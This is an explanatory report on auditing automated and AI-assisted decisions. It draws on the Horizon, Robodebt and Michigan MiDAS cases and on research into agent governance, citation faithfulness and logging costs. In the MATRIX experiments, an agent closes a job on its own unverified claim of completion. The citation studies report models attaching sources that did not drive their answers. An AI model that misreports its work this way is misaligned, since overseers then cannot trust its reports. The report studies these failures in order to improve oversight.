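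### What routine AI-assisted decisions lack

The FDA's statisticians rarely have to work out the steps this way, because the analysis plan and Define-XML describe them in advance. The Duke team had not fixed its models before testing them, which the Institute of Medicine considers a serious flaw. A lender's rule may leave details unspecified, as with the bonus in the loan example. Its staff may also change a prompt or a model between two applications, so an auditor has to find out which method was in use on each day.

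Raw data alone are not enough to reproduce a result. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required researchers to deposit their raw data. Ten of the papers could not be reproduced even in principle. In their own reports, Baggerly and Coombes now combine the text with the code that produces each result, list the software versions, and label groups by name instead of 0 and 1. Standard formats also save work, but lenders have no equivalent of SDTM, the clinical trial data standard, that would give an applicant's debts the same column names everywhere. An auditor therefore has to learn each lender's system.

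Access to the records and code may matter most. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if a company doesn't send the data. The Duke tests did not go through the FDA's review for experimental devices, and the Institute of Medicine thinks such a review would probably have uncovered some of the problems before any patient was treated. The MD Anderson statisticians could only write letters. Even the NCI pressed for data and code on the cisplatin test only after it discovered it was partly funding one of the trials. Someone denied a loan usually has less power than any of them to obtain the records and code.

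A lender could still copy one inexpensive part of the system by writing a file like Define-XML for the debt ratio. For each number, the file would give the source table and column and the exact calculation. The entry for income might read "average gross pay over the twelve months before the application, from the payroll table, without bonuses". An auditor could then write an independent calculation without asking the lender what the numbers mean.

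## Public decisions that rested on derived figures

The Post Office in Britain, the welfare department in Australia and the unemployment agency in Michigan each accused large numbers of people of owing money because of figures that software had calculated. All three used conventional automated systems, not AI agents. They are useful comparisons because a court, a royal commission and an official review established in detail what officials had and had not checked, and few AI-assisted decisions have had that kind of scrutiny.

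### How Horizon arrived at a shortfall

Subpostmasters run local post office branches under contract with the Post Office, a state-owned company. In 2000, the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in all its branches. As the High Court judge Fraser (2019) explains in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the cash and stock in a branch were supposed to agree with Horizon's figures at the start of each trading period, which lasted four or five weeks. Horizon then recorded every transaction and delivery, and added these changes to the starting amounts to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should have at the end. If staff counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

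A shortfall can come from missing money or from a wrong calculation. In an invented example, a branch should hold £12,000 after a customer deposits £500.

| What happened | Deposits typed | Deposits recorded | Expected cash | Cash in the till | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stole £500 | 1 | 1 | £12,000 | £11,500 | £500 |
| The clerk entered the deposit twice | 2 | 2 | £12,500 | £12,000 | £500 |
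| The software recorded the deposit twice | 1 | 2 | £12,500 | £12,000 | £500 |

The shortfall is £500 in every row, and adding up the recorded transactions again would not change it. Only the keystrokes show whether the clerk or the software made the mistake.

The Post Office blamed shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime by subpostmasters and held them responsible for the money. It could also prosecute them privately, so the organisation claiming the money could decide whether to bring criminal charges. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. An Act of Parliament quashed these convictions in May 2024.

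### The audit data that the Post Office seldom consulted

Horizon kept the keystrokes in a separate store of audit data, the only source that held them all. In the judgment, Fraser describes this store as a complete record of what happened in a branch (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026). The system wrote each entry once, and staff could read it as often as they needed.

The Post Office could not access the data store directly. It had to send requests to Fujitsu, which operated Horizon and charged for requests above a yearly allowance. The two sides disputed the price, but the figures they discussed were in the hundreds of pounds per request.

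Experts for both sides agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before it decided how to handle a discrepancy or issued a "transaction correction", an adjustment to a branch's accounts. In many years it issued more than 100,000 of these corrections. Instead of the full audit data, the Post Office relied on management data, including reports from a system called Credence. The accounting firm E&Y warned in 2011 that some users could change Credence reports without a documented request, test or approval.

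A dispute over a telephone bill showed that Credence could be wrong. In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a bill of £76.09. Credence indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed the payment, and the Post Office issued a correction, which he paid. But he denied making the reversal and, fearing for his reputation, brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. Fraser points out that the Post Office would otherwise have kept money it was not entitled to.

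The Post Office argued that consulting the audit data for every correction would be disproportionate. The subpostmasters' own expert agreed that this would be very slow and expensive, and Fraser accepted the point for routine corrections. But he said the Post Office should have consulted the audit data, as the "best evidence available", when a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall, and certainly when it prosecuted. He did not accept Fujitsu's fees as an excuse for not doing so.

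### What the High Court found about Horizon

Fraser judged the three versions of the system separately and found the original, in use until 2010, "not remotely robust". He found the first online version slightly better, but its record did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. Both sides' experts considered the version introduced in 2017 relatively robust. For 2000 to 2017, Fraser found a material risk that Horizon had caused any given unexplained shortfall.

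Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. Some Fujitsu staff had long known about faults, and in 2006 one wrote that "this bug has been around for years". The trial did not establish how many shortfalls the software caused, because Fraser left individual losses to later proceedings and neither company had kept the records needed for a count.

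Fraser also mentions gaps and duplicate entries in the audit data store. Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into the original system without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which Fujitsu's witnesses first denied and then admitted shortly before the trial. An auditor recomputing a branch's position would therefore also have needed a log of Fujitsu's interventions. Fraser found that for years Fujitsu had lacked proper records of how its staff used their most powerful access rights.

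Horizon's figures went through reconciliation, in which software compared many transactions with the records of outside organisations such as banks. A mismatch led to a manual fix or a transaction correction. Reconciliation could reveal that a branch's figure was wrong, but not whether the subpostmaster or the software was at fault.

### The presumption that computers work correctly

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) explains. According to *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* (Law Society of Ireland), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer had worked properly, until its repeal took effect in 2000, the year Horizon reached all branches.

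A subpostmaster could rebut the presumption by pointing to a bug, but evidence of bugs was hard for subpostmasters to get. Horizon did not alert them to its bugs, and the experts agreed that some causes of shortfalls were difficult or impossible to identify from the reports available in a branch. BCS, a professional body for computing, told the government that defendants in such cases had struggled to obtain system logs and error reports, according to Computer Weekly.

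The Ministry of Justice opened a review in January 2025 with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence that has since closed. One option was to make prosecutors prove that their software works before a court accepts its output, though this could lengthen cases with large amounts of digital evidence. The university project PROBabLE Futures (2025) responded in favour of moving the burden to the prosecution, because even a software expert, let alone a defendant, may find it hard to explain how an algorithm works.

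An earlier proposal, the Marshall report, would begin with disclosure of a system's known faults. If the disclosure showed shortcomings, the party relying on the computer evidence would have to prove that none of the bugs might affect that evidence, according to the Law Society Gazette. This is narrower than proving that the software works in general, and it makes better use of the lists of known bugs that companies such as Fujitsu keep. It would not help with unrecorded bugs.

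By May 2026, a formal amendment to the legal presumption on computer evidence had come before the House of Lords, and the minister Lord Stockwood had said that the government was working towards a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The presumption still applied. A member of the Lords complained that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches had used before Horizon (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

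Changing the presumption would not solve the whole problem. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry cautioned that new rules of evidence would not prevent deliberate failures to disclose evidence, which it says happened in the Post Office cases.

### Robodebt and the averaged year

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, including payments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave totals for longer periods. The scheme estimated fortnightly income using income averaging, which spread a person's earnings evenly over the fortnights.

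Suppose someone earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other 13. Their annual income is A$13,000, an average of A$500 over the 26 fortnights. Under the invented rules for this example, the full benefit is A$600 per fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefit |
|---|---|---|
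| Actual income | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$400 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$2,600, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging also understates income in the fortnights the person worked, but this doesn't cancel the error, because the person claimed no benefit then. An auditor who compared annual totals would find that they match at A$13,000.

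Averaging is harmless for someone with the same pay all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, explains in Austaxpolicy that many benefit recipients did not have steady earnings. Students were especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission published its report in July 2023. The report's preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

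Recipients had to supply payslips or bank statements to correct a debt, even though the department had never proved it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for some periods, had no telephone number. The commission also heard evidence that officials refused to review debts without these documents. Some of the payslips would have been more than five years old. A person who had thrown them away, or whose former employer had closed, might be unable to disprove the debt.

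According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. After complaints, the agency reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered every case in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The last column and the total percentage in this table are calculated from the agency's figures.

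| How the agency reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

An earlier review of 22,427 automated decisions found an error rate of 93%, according to a member of Congress cited by the Associated Press (2017). The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases they received may have differed from the rest. But their involvement was clearly not enough, since the agency reversed nearly half of their findings too.

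In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Recomputing the overpayment from wage records would have confirmed the agency's figure and left the false accusation in place, because those records cannot establish what a claimant intended.

In other cases, the amount itself was wrong. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people had not earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. As with Robodebt, the total could be accurate without showing in which weeks the money was earned.

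Few people had challenged the findings. About 5,000 fraud cases from the same period went through appeals, roughly 7% of the cases in the review and appeals combined. An agency that judged the system by its appeals would have seen only a small part of the problem. Refunds would also have been misleading. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review, the agency reported that it owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, and that in many cases it had collected none of the penalty. By August, it was refunding more than US$20.8 million.

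### Whether better lineage would have been enough

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the source records exist? | Yes, in the audit store, with some gaps | Often, on payslips and bank statements | Often for weekly pay, but not for intent |
| Who could reach them? | Fujitsu directly, the Post Office on request | Recipients, their banks and employers | Employers and claimants |
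| Who had to disprove the figure? | The subpostmaster | The recipient | The claimant, by appealing |
| What could lineage have added? | A link from a shortfall to its keystrokes | A warning that the income was an average | A warning that the wages covered a whole quarter |

Better lineage would have helped subpostmasters most. If the accounts had linked every recorded deposit to the keystrokes behind it, software could have flagged any deposit that the clerk typed once but the accounts recorded twice. A subpostmaster with access to that link could have reported the fault without hiring an accountant. However, the Post Office could already retrieve the keystrokes and rarely did, so it might not have read a more convenient record either.

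With a complete lineage record, an auditor could have traced a Robodebt debt to a genuine tax office figure in a few steps. Comparing the period that figure covered with the fortnight used in the benefit rule would have revealed the mismatch at once. The loan example has a similar problem, since one payslip cannot establish a year's income. But the officials who designed Robodebt had chosen averaging themselves, so they didn't need a lineage record to discover it.

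The law explains part of what happened. The royal commission found Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", so even correct arithmetic on averaged income would not have produced a lawful debt. In its preface, the commission remarked on how little interest there seems to have been in whether the scheme was lawful. In Britain, the legal presumption that computers work correctly allowed the Post Office to use Horizon's figures in court without first proving that the system was reliable.

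Money also mattered. The Post Office could recover shortfalls from subpostmasters, and its documents suggest that Fujitsu's charges sometimes discouraged requests for audit data. Robodebt promised savings to the government. In Michigan, the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. This does not prove that anyone tolerated false findings for the income, but the income gave the agency less reason to look for them.

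The cost of checking is a weaker explanation. If 70% of Michigan's findings were faulty, the chance that three randomly chosen cases would all be sound was 0.3³, or 2.7%. Investigating three cases as thoroughly as the later review did would almost certainly have exposed at least one false accusation. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters' claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. That money would have paid for 200,000 requests for audit data at an assumed £500 each.

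Managers also failed to act on warnings. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. At the Horizon trial, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others testified that £2,000 had vanished from the system when he moved it between terminals. The Post Office answered that this could not have happened if he had followed the correct steps. Fraser called its general attitude "institutional obstinacy" and compared it to insisting that the earth is flat. Fujitsu's staff sometimes ruled out user error in their notes on a fault but closed the case under a misleading code, so anyone who relied on the codes would have undercounted software faults.

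Some of Michigan's later changes dealt with incentives as well as data. The agreement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) gave the agency an opportunity to confirm wages with claimants, and the agency continued to delay collection while an appeal was pending. An agency that cannot collect until it has answered a challenge has a financial reason to check its figures quickly, because it bears the cost of delay instead of the person it has accused.

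## Errors that a matching recomputation does not reveal

Recomputation alone cannot reveal a false source record, a wrong rule, a figure that did not affect the outcome, or a mistake made in both the pipeline and the audit, so an auditor needs other evidence to find each of these. For example, an auditor who used Robodebt's own averaging method would have arrived at the same unlawful debts.

### Source records that are false or misleading

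If a loan applicant submits a payslip that belongs to a relative with the same name, an auditor who recomputes the ratio from it will get the same result as the pipeline. The best remedy is to compare the record with one from a different origin, such as a bank statement.

Genuine records can mislead too. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to families who live in the UK. In 2024, it began a pilot that used airline data from the Home Office to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office passed on the names of claimants who appeared to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data show who intended to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by land through Ireland also appeared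 to be still abroad. An auditor who recounted the weeks from the same data would have wrongly confirmed these absences.

In the pilot, experienced staff first checked HMRC's payroll tax system, PAYE, for signs of a continuing job. This cleared 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, the change led to many more eligible claimants losing their payments. If the early check had cleared the same share as in the pilot, about 2,900 claimants would have avoided a suspension.

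The share of investigated matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible also fell, from 54% to 38%. This is weaker evidence for the check because both percentages include the matches that PAYE cleared, and because HMRC had meanwhile extended the search from one year of travel to five and allowed people to confirm their eligibility by telephone. HMRC restored the early check in March 2026 and added data on sea and rail crossings.

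A PAYE record can support an employee's claim to live in the UK, but the lack of one doesn't show that a parent without a job lives abroad. Two records can also agree and still mislead. Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week, and a carer who earns more than a weekly limit (£196 from April 2025) loses all of it. Liz Sayce's *Independent Review Carers Allowance Overpayments Report* describes a carer whose monthly invoices were sometimes paid late, which made the carer appear to have received too much benefit. A bank statement would confirm that the money arrived that month, but only the invoice shows when the carer earned it.

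### Rules that do not match the law

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Carer's Allowance, also gave its staff a faulty rule. The regulations allow officials to average fluctuating earnings over one cycle of work if there is a recognisable one, and otherwise over five weeks or another period that gives a more accurate result.

A carer who earns £160 a week for six weeks and £260 a week for the next two exceeds the £196 weekly limit twice, but the average over all eight weeks is £185, which is within the limit. The Sayce review found that guidance from 2020 restricted averaging so much that it was inconsistent with the regulations, and DWP staff said that averaging almost never happened. An auditor who took the rule from this guidance would have confirmed overpayments that the law might not recognise.

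In April 2026, DWP accepted in *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* that its guidance had not accurately reflected the law between April 2015 and September 2025. It will review more than 200,000 cases, and around 25,000 carers could have their debts reduced, cancelled or refunded.

Robodebt made the opposite error by averaging income where the law did not allow it. To find either kind of error, an auditor has to start from the law or contract behind a rule and check the organisation's internal guidance against it.

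### The MATRIX experiments

Software can enforce a faulty rule consistently. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) tested MATRIX, a program that supervises AI agents. MATRIX records which policies and facts each decision relies on, which tasks follow from it, and what evidence shows that each task is complete. Salas calls work "governed" if someone can inspect all of these records, and measures this separately from whether the outcome is correct.

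| Measure | Without MATRIX | With MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the expected action | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs that cited a record that did not govern the decision | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Runs that closed a job with evidence missing | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Runs that were up to date after a policy change | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tasks repeated after that change | 18 | 3 |
| Runs on incomplete cases that ended in referral to a person | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

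The first two rows come from five scenarios, each run three times, with 13 company records that included drafts and expired waivers. In one scenario, the agent without MATRIX correctly approved a harmless visual change to an internal tool but cited a branding standard for public material. MATRIX avoided such errors by having the model judge separately which records applied, which took 21 model calls instead of 15. A stricter version required that judgement in every scenario but still cited an irrelevant exception in two of 15 runs.

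In the next test, an agent had to complete six tasks before a company could use a new supplier. The evidence for one task, a data-protection agreement, was inadequate. The agent had the same plan with and without MATRIX, and the model had already reviewed that plan. Without MATRIX, the agent accepted its own claim to have finished and closed the job. MATRIX kept the task open. In a follow-up test, it requested the missing evidence and checked the countersigned agreement before closing the job.

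Salas then changed a privacy policy in a way that affected only one of the six tasks. MATRIX used its dependency records to find and repeat that task. The comparison system had no such records and safely repeated all six. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison system repeated 18.

In these tests, MATRIX rarely changed the business outcome. It did so in a stress test where software summarized a history that was too long for the model. A model with MATRIX's records correctly recovered a past correction in all 40 runs of each of three trials, while a model with only the summary did so in 1, 7 and 0 runs. When the history was short, both succeeded every time.

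The last row of the table concerns a completeness rule, which lists the kinds of policy that must be on file before an agent may decide. The model never made a referral on its own when a required policy was missing, but the rule forced one every time. The rule forced no referrals in the 120 runs in which the file was complete.

Salas then applied a completeness rule to 30 invented case files that AI agents had compiled separately. Other agents judged whether each file was complete, without seeing the rule.

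| Reviewers' verdict | Files | Files the rule blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 23 | 23 |
| Complete | 7 | 7 |

The rule blocked every file, so its sensitivity (the share of incomplete files it blocked) was 100% and its specificity (the share of complete files it let through) was 0%. It still agreed with the reviewers on 76.7% of the files, because they had judged that share incomplete. After a repair, Salas tested the rule on a set of 40 files, and it still blocked 17 of the 20 complete ones. An auditor who recomputed these results with the same rule would have matched them exactly.

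Salas wrote the main test cases himself, and they were few. Some of MATRIX's successes also follow directly from its design, so the figures do not predict how it would perform in a company. The failed test is more informative because its files came from outside the setting in which he wrote the rule. The reviewers were AI agents too, and they disagreed on four of the 30 files, but the rule let nothing through, so it would still fail even if a few verdicts were wrong. A lender should test its own rules on files that somebody else has chosen, including some that ought to pass.

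### Figures that did not drive the decision

Suppose a pipeline refuses a loan and gives a debt ratio of 45.7% as the reason. The ratio matches the records, but the model may have refused the loan because of the applicant's address and added the ratio afterwards. Citations raise a similar problem, since a model may answer from memory and attach a plausible source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore treats a citation as faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement.

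*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tests how much each document influences a model's answer by giving the model a question and ten documents, then removing one document at a time and asking again. Changes in the answer's wording make up 80% of a document's influence score, and changes in the answer's citations make up the rest. In the paper's worked example, the model correctly answered that the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were both American and cited the two right documents.

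| | High influence score | Low influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 document | 1 document |
| Not cited | 7 documents | 1 document |

A check of the citations would have found nothing wrong, although seven other documents also affected the answer.

This is one example from a small model, and the labels "high" and "low" are relative. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest-scoring document must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed most of the wording, but a reworded answer may mean the same thing. The score can also miss a document that makes the model more certain without changing its words. Faizan and Alharthi ran 7,405 questions in all, but switched off the removal step for that run because it would have required about eleven model calls per question.

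Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a larger controlled test. They copied four words from a model's own answer into a passage it had not cited, then repeated the question. In one case, the model had cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The test shows that a citation can follow matching words instead of evidence. Its rates come from deliberate interference with a fairly small model, so they do not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

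Even a complete log may not reveal a model's reasons. It contains the input and output text, but the output depends on calculations with billions of numbers, none of which is labelled "address" or "ratio". Two models could produce identical logs for this applicant, both with the output "refused because the ratio is above 40%", even though one responded to the ratio and the other to the address.

An auditor can learn more by changing the inputs. If the auditor lowers the ratio to 38% and the model still refuses the loan in repeated runs, something else is enough to cause a refusal. Removing a document is less conclusive, because another document may contain the same fact. For a fixed limit such as 40%, the simplest solution is to have ordinary code refuse every loan above it, so that the ratio determines those refusals by design.

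### Mistakes that the auditor repeats

An auditor who writes a new query and new code avoids copying the pipeline's search limit and bugs, but can still make its other mistakes too.

Checking an answer with a second AI model often helps less than expected, because models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

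A model from another company may still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct link between the models. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. These were older models, so the exact rates may have changed.

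Repeating a check also adds less than the number of repetitions suggests. If k checks have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent checks:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of an automatic checker of mathematical answers were correlated. The checker marked eight answers to each question, and the correlation between its errors was 0.53, which made the eight checks equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. The errors were almost uncorrelated when answers differed only in simple formatting, but strongly correlated for fractions and square roots.

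Suppose a lender's pipeline and the auditor each get 5% of debt ratios wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of loans (0.05²). With a correlation of 0.53, both would be wrong on about 2.8% (0.05² + 0.53 × 0.05 × 0.95), eleven times as many. Some of these loans would still produce a mismatch, because the two wrong figures might differ.

Independence therefore has to cover code, data access and people.

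| Area | How the auditor could repeat the error | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Reuses the lender's function for the ratio | Writes new code and tests it on cases with known answers |
| Data access | Searches with the lender's tool | Queries the database directly and gets some records from outside |
| People | Asks the lender's staff what "income" means | Writes down an interpretation of the rule before seeing theirs |

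Errors are hardest to notice when people share them. Two DWP officials could have assessed a carer's earnings separately and made the same mistake because both followed the 2020 guidance. Independence also depends on authority. Salas argues that a verifier needs a fixed statement of the required evidence, access to proof from outside the agent, a permanent record of failed attempts, and the power to stop a job from closing. An auditor without that power can find an error but cannot stop the lender from approving the loan.

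### Decisions that rest on judgement

An insurer may reject an injury claim because it does not believe the only witness. No calculation can derive the witness's credibility from the file, but an auditor can check the facts behind the judgement. If the insurer's report bases this judgement on the witness giving three different dates for the accident, the auditor can count the dates in the statements. The auditor can also check the times and amounts in the report, and whether the model received the full statements. A person must still decide whether three dates suggest dishonesty or ordinary forgetfulness.

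Sometimes only one part of a calculation requires judgement. For the carer who earned £160 for six weeks and then £260 for two, that part is the averaging period, which the regulations do not fix.

| Period | Average weekly earnings | Result under the £196 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Last five weeks | £200 | Over |
| All eight weeks | £185 | Within |

The Sayce review cites a 2003 case in which a commissioner called averaging a "matter of judgment" and noted that the arithmetic can be correct whichever period one uses. In a more recent case, a tribunal averaged a carer's earnings over a whole year, which brought her below the limit and cancelled the overpayment.

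An auditor can calculate the result under each defensible reading, as with the unclear bonus in the loan example. The results differ for this carer, so the auditor should report both results and find out who chose the period and why.

For judgements that come up often, two people can decide the same sample of cases without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, the outcome depends heavily on who decides. Agreement is more reassuring, but two people with the same training may share a bias.

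### Problems that move to an unchecked figure

If staff know that auditors recompute only the debt ratio, they can improve that ratio while making other parts of the loan worse. For example, a lender could extend a loan from five years to ten at the same interest rate. The monthly payment and the ratio would fall and every recomputation would match, but the applicant would pay more interest in total.

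The Carer's Allowance cases provide partial evidence for this concern. HMRC alerted DWP when a carer's earnings might be over the limit. The Sayce review found that DWP could meet its target for the amount of overpaid benefit identified by investigating only half of the alerts. An algorithm picked the ones likely to uncover the most money. Many of the other debts continued to grow. DWP has since committed to checking every alert.

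HMRC's performance measures for its travel-data scheme also focused on finding ineligible claimants. When the National Audit Office asked how long eligible claimants had waited on average for their payments to resume, HMRC could not provide a figure. In both organisations, a problem grew in an area managers were not measuring, but there is no sign that staff deliberately shifted it there. Neither scheme involved an audit by recomputation.

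A lender can make such shifts easier to detect by varying which figures its auditors check and by tracking related ones, such as loan length and total interest. A cluster of ratios just under 40% would also justify a closer look, although applicants who borrow as much as the rule allows would produce the same pattern.

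## What logging costs, and how long records may be kept

A lender that wants its decisions to be recomputable pays to capture records while the pipeline runs, store them, build the software, and review the results. Capture and storage costs are the easiest to measure, but human review is probably the most expensive.

### Capturing lineage during a run

Record-level lineage slows a database down because the database has to record which rows went into each result. Psallidas and Wu (2018) built this recording into the database engine in *Smoke*. ProvSQL rewrites queries instead, and *ProvSQL* (2025) reports how long this takes. Both papers tested their systems on queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates business reports.

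Two other systems record the work of AI agents. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to the programs, files and network connections that result from it. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) combines the agent's own log with a separate record of what the machine did.

| System | Hardware and workload | Running time compared with no capture |
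|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Laptop with 8 GB of memory, four queries on 1 GB of data | At most 1.22 times |
| ProvSQL | 16-core desktop with 64 GB of memory, queries on 1 to 10 GB of data | Under 4 times for the queries that finished |
| AgentLoupe | 4-core server with 8 GB of memory, three coding tasks in Claude Code | 1.04 to 1.08 times |
| ExecWeave | Linux, three fixed workloads | 1.6 to 5.1 times |

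How much logging slows a query depends heavily on where the links are recorded. When Psallidas and Wu sent each link to a separate storage system, one type of query took up to 250 times as long. Logging totals can also take a lot of memory. In the ProvSQL tests, a query with eight totals and similar calculations over the largest table ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 GB. Adding up one applicant's four debts would not cause this problem, but calculating a bank's total exposure might.

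The two agent systems ran different workloads, so their figures are not directly comparable. AgentLoupe added eight seconds to a coding task that normally took 100. ExecWeave's portable collector checks the machine at intervals, so it can miss a program that starts and finishes between checks, despite its higher overhead.

A lender may only need its harness to log each step, rather than monitor the whole machine. This logging adds negligible delay, since AuditWeave took about 22 microseconds per event. The harness can also send entries to another computer in batches, as *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes, but a crash could destroy entries it has not yet sent.

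A lender can also work out the lineage only when an auditor asks for it. *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024) presents a system that saves some intermediate results during a query and uses them later to find the source rows. Finding the rows took 0.23 seconds on average and 2.25 seconds at most. A lender can use this method only if the old version of the debt register still exists.

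### Storage for 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose the lender makes 10,000 decisions a day and stores 200 kilobytes of prompts and tool outputs for each. That comes to 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year. An auditor also needs the debt register as it stood on the day of each decision. In this example, the register takes up 50 GB and 1% of it changes each day.

| What the lender keeps | Per day | In the first year |
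|---|---|---|
| Logs only | 2 GB | 730 GB |
| Logs and a full copy of the register every day | 52 GB | 18,980 GB |
| Logs, one full copy and each day's changes | 2.5 GB | About 960 GB |

Storing daily copies multiplies the total by 26, while storing only the changes adds less than a third. Even the largest total, 18,980 GB, is affordable. It costs about $380 a month at an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

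But the estimate of 200 KB could be far too low. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) examined a working system that prepares price quotes for a supply chain. The median task left 715 KB on disk, but a tenth of tasks left 81 MB or more. According to its operator, the system had accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work, an average of 56 MB per round. If each decision took that much storage, 10,000 decisions a day would take up 560 GB, 280 times the lender's estimate. A storage budget has to use the average rather than the median, because a few very long cases can account for most of the data.

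Much of this data is repetition, because some agent software saves the entire history again after every step. Yu and colleagues gave eight agent frameworks the same questions about 600 kilobytes of documents. LangGraph's standard setup kept 5.10 MB per task, while the OpenAI Agents SDK kept 0.33 MB. Both answered every question correctly and kept enough to reconstruct the conversation the model received. At 10,000 tasks a day, LangGraph's setup would produce 51 GB daily, compared with 3.1 GB for a leaner configuration that preserves the same history.

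The researchers also wrote a program that stores each long piece of text once and replaces the copies with references. It reduced the stored data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and every file passed their restoration tests. But a restored file contains only what the original did, so a log could pass the tests and still lack the fourth debt in the loan example, which the model never received.

### Engineering and review

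That program took about 300 lines of code, and AgentLoupe requires no changes to an agent's source code. But both are research prototypes, and neither paper reports the working hours involved. Yu and colleagues left deletion and privacy between customers out of their design. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels connect the wrong events. A lender would have to solve such problems before it could rely on either tool.

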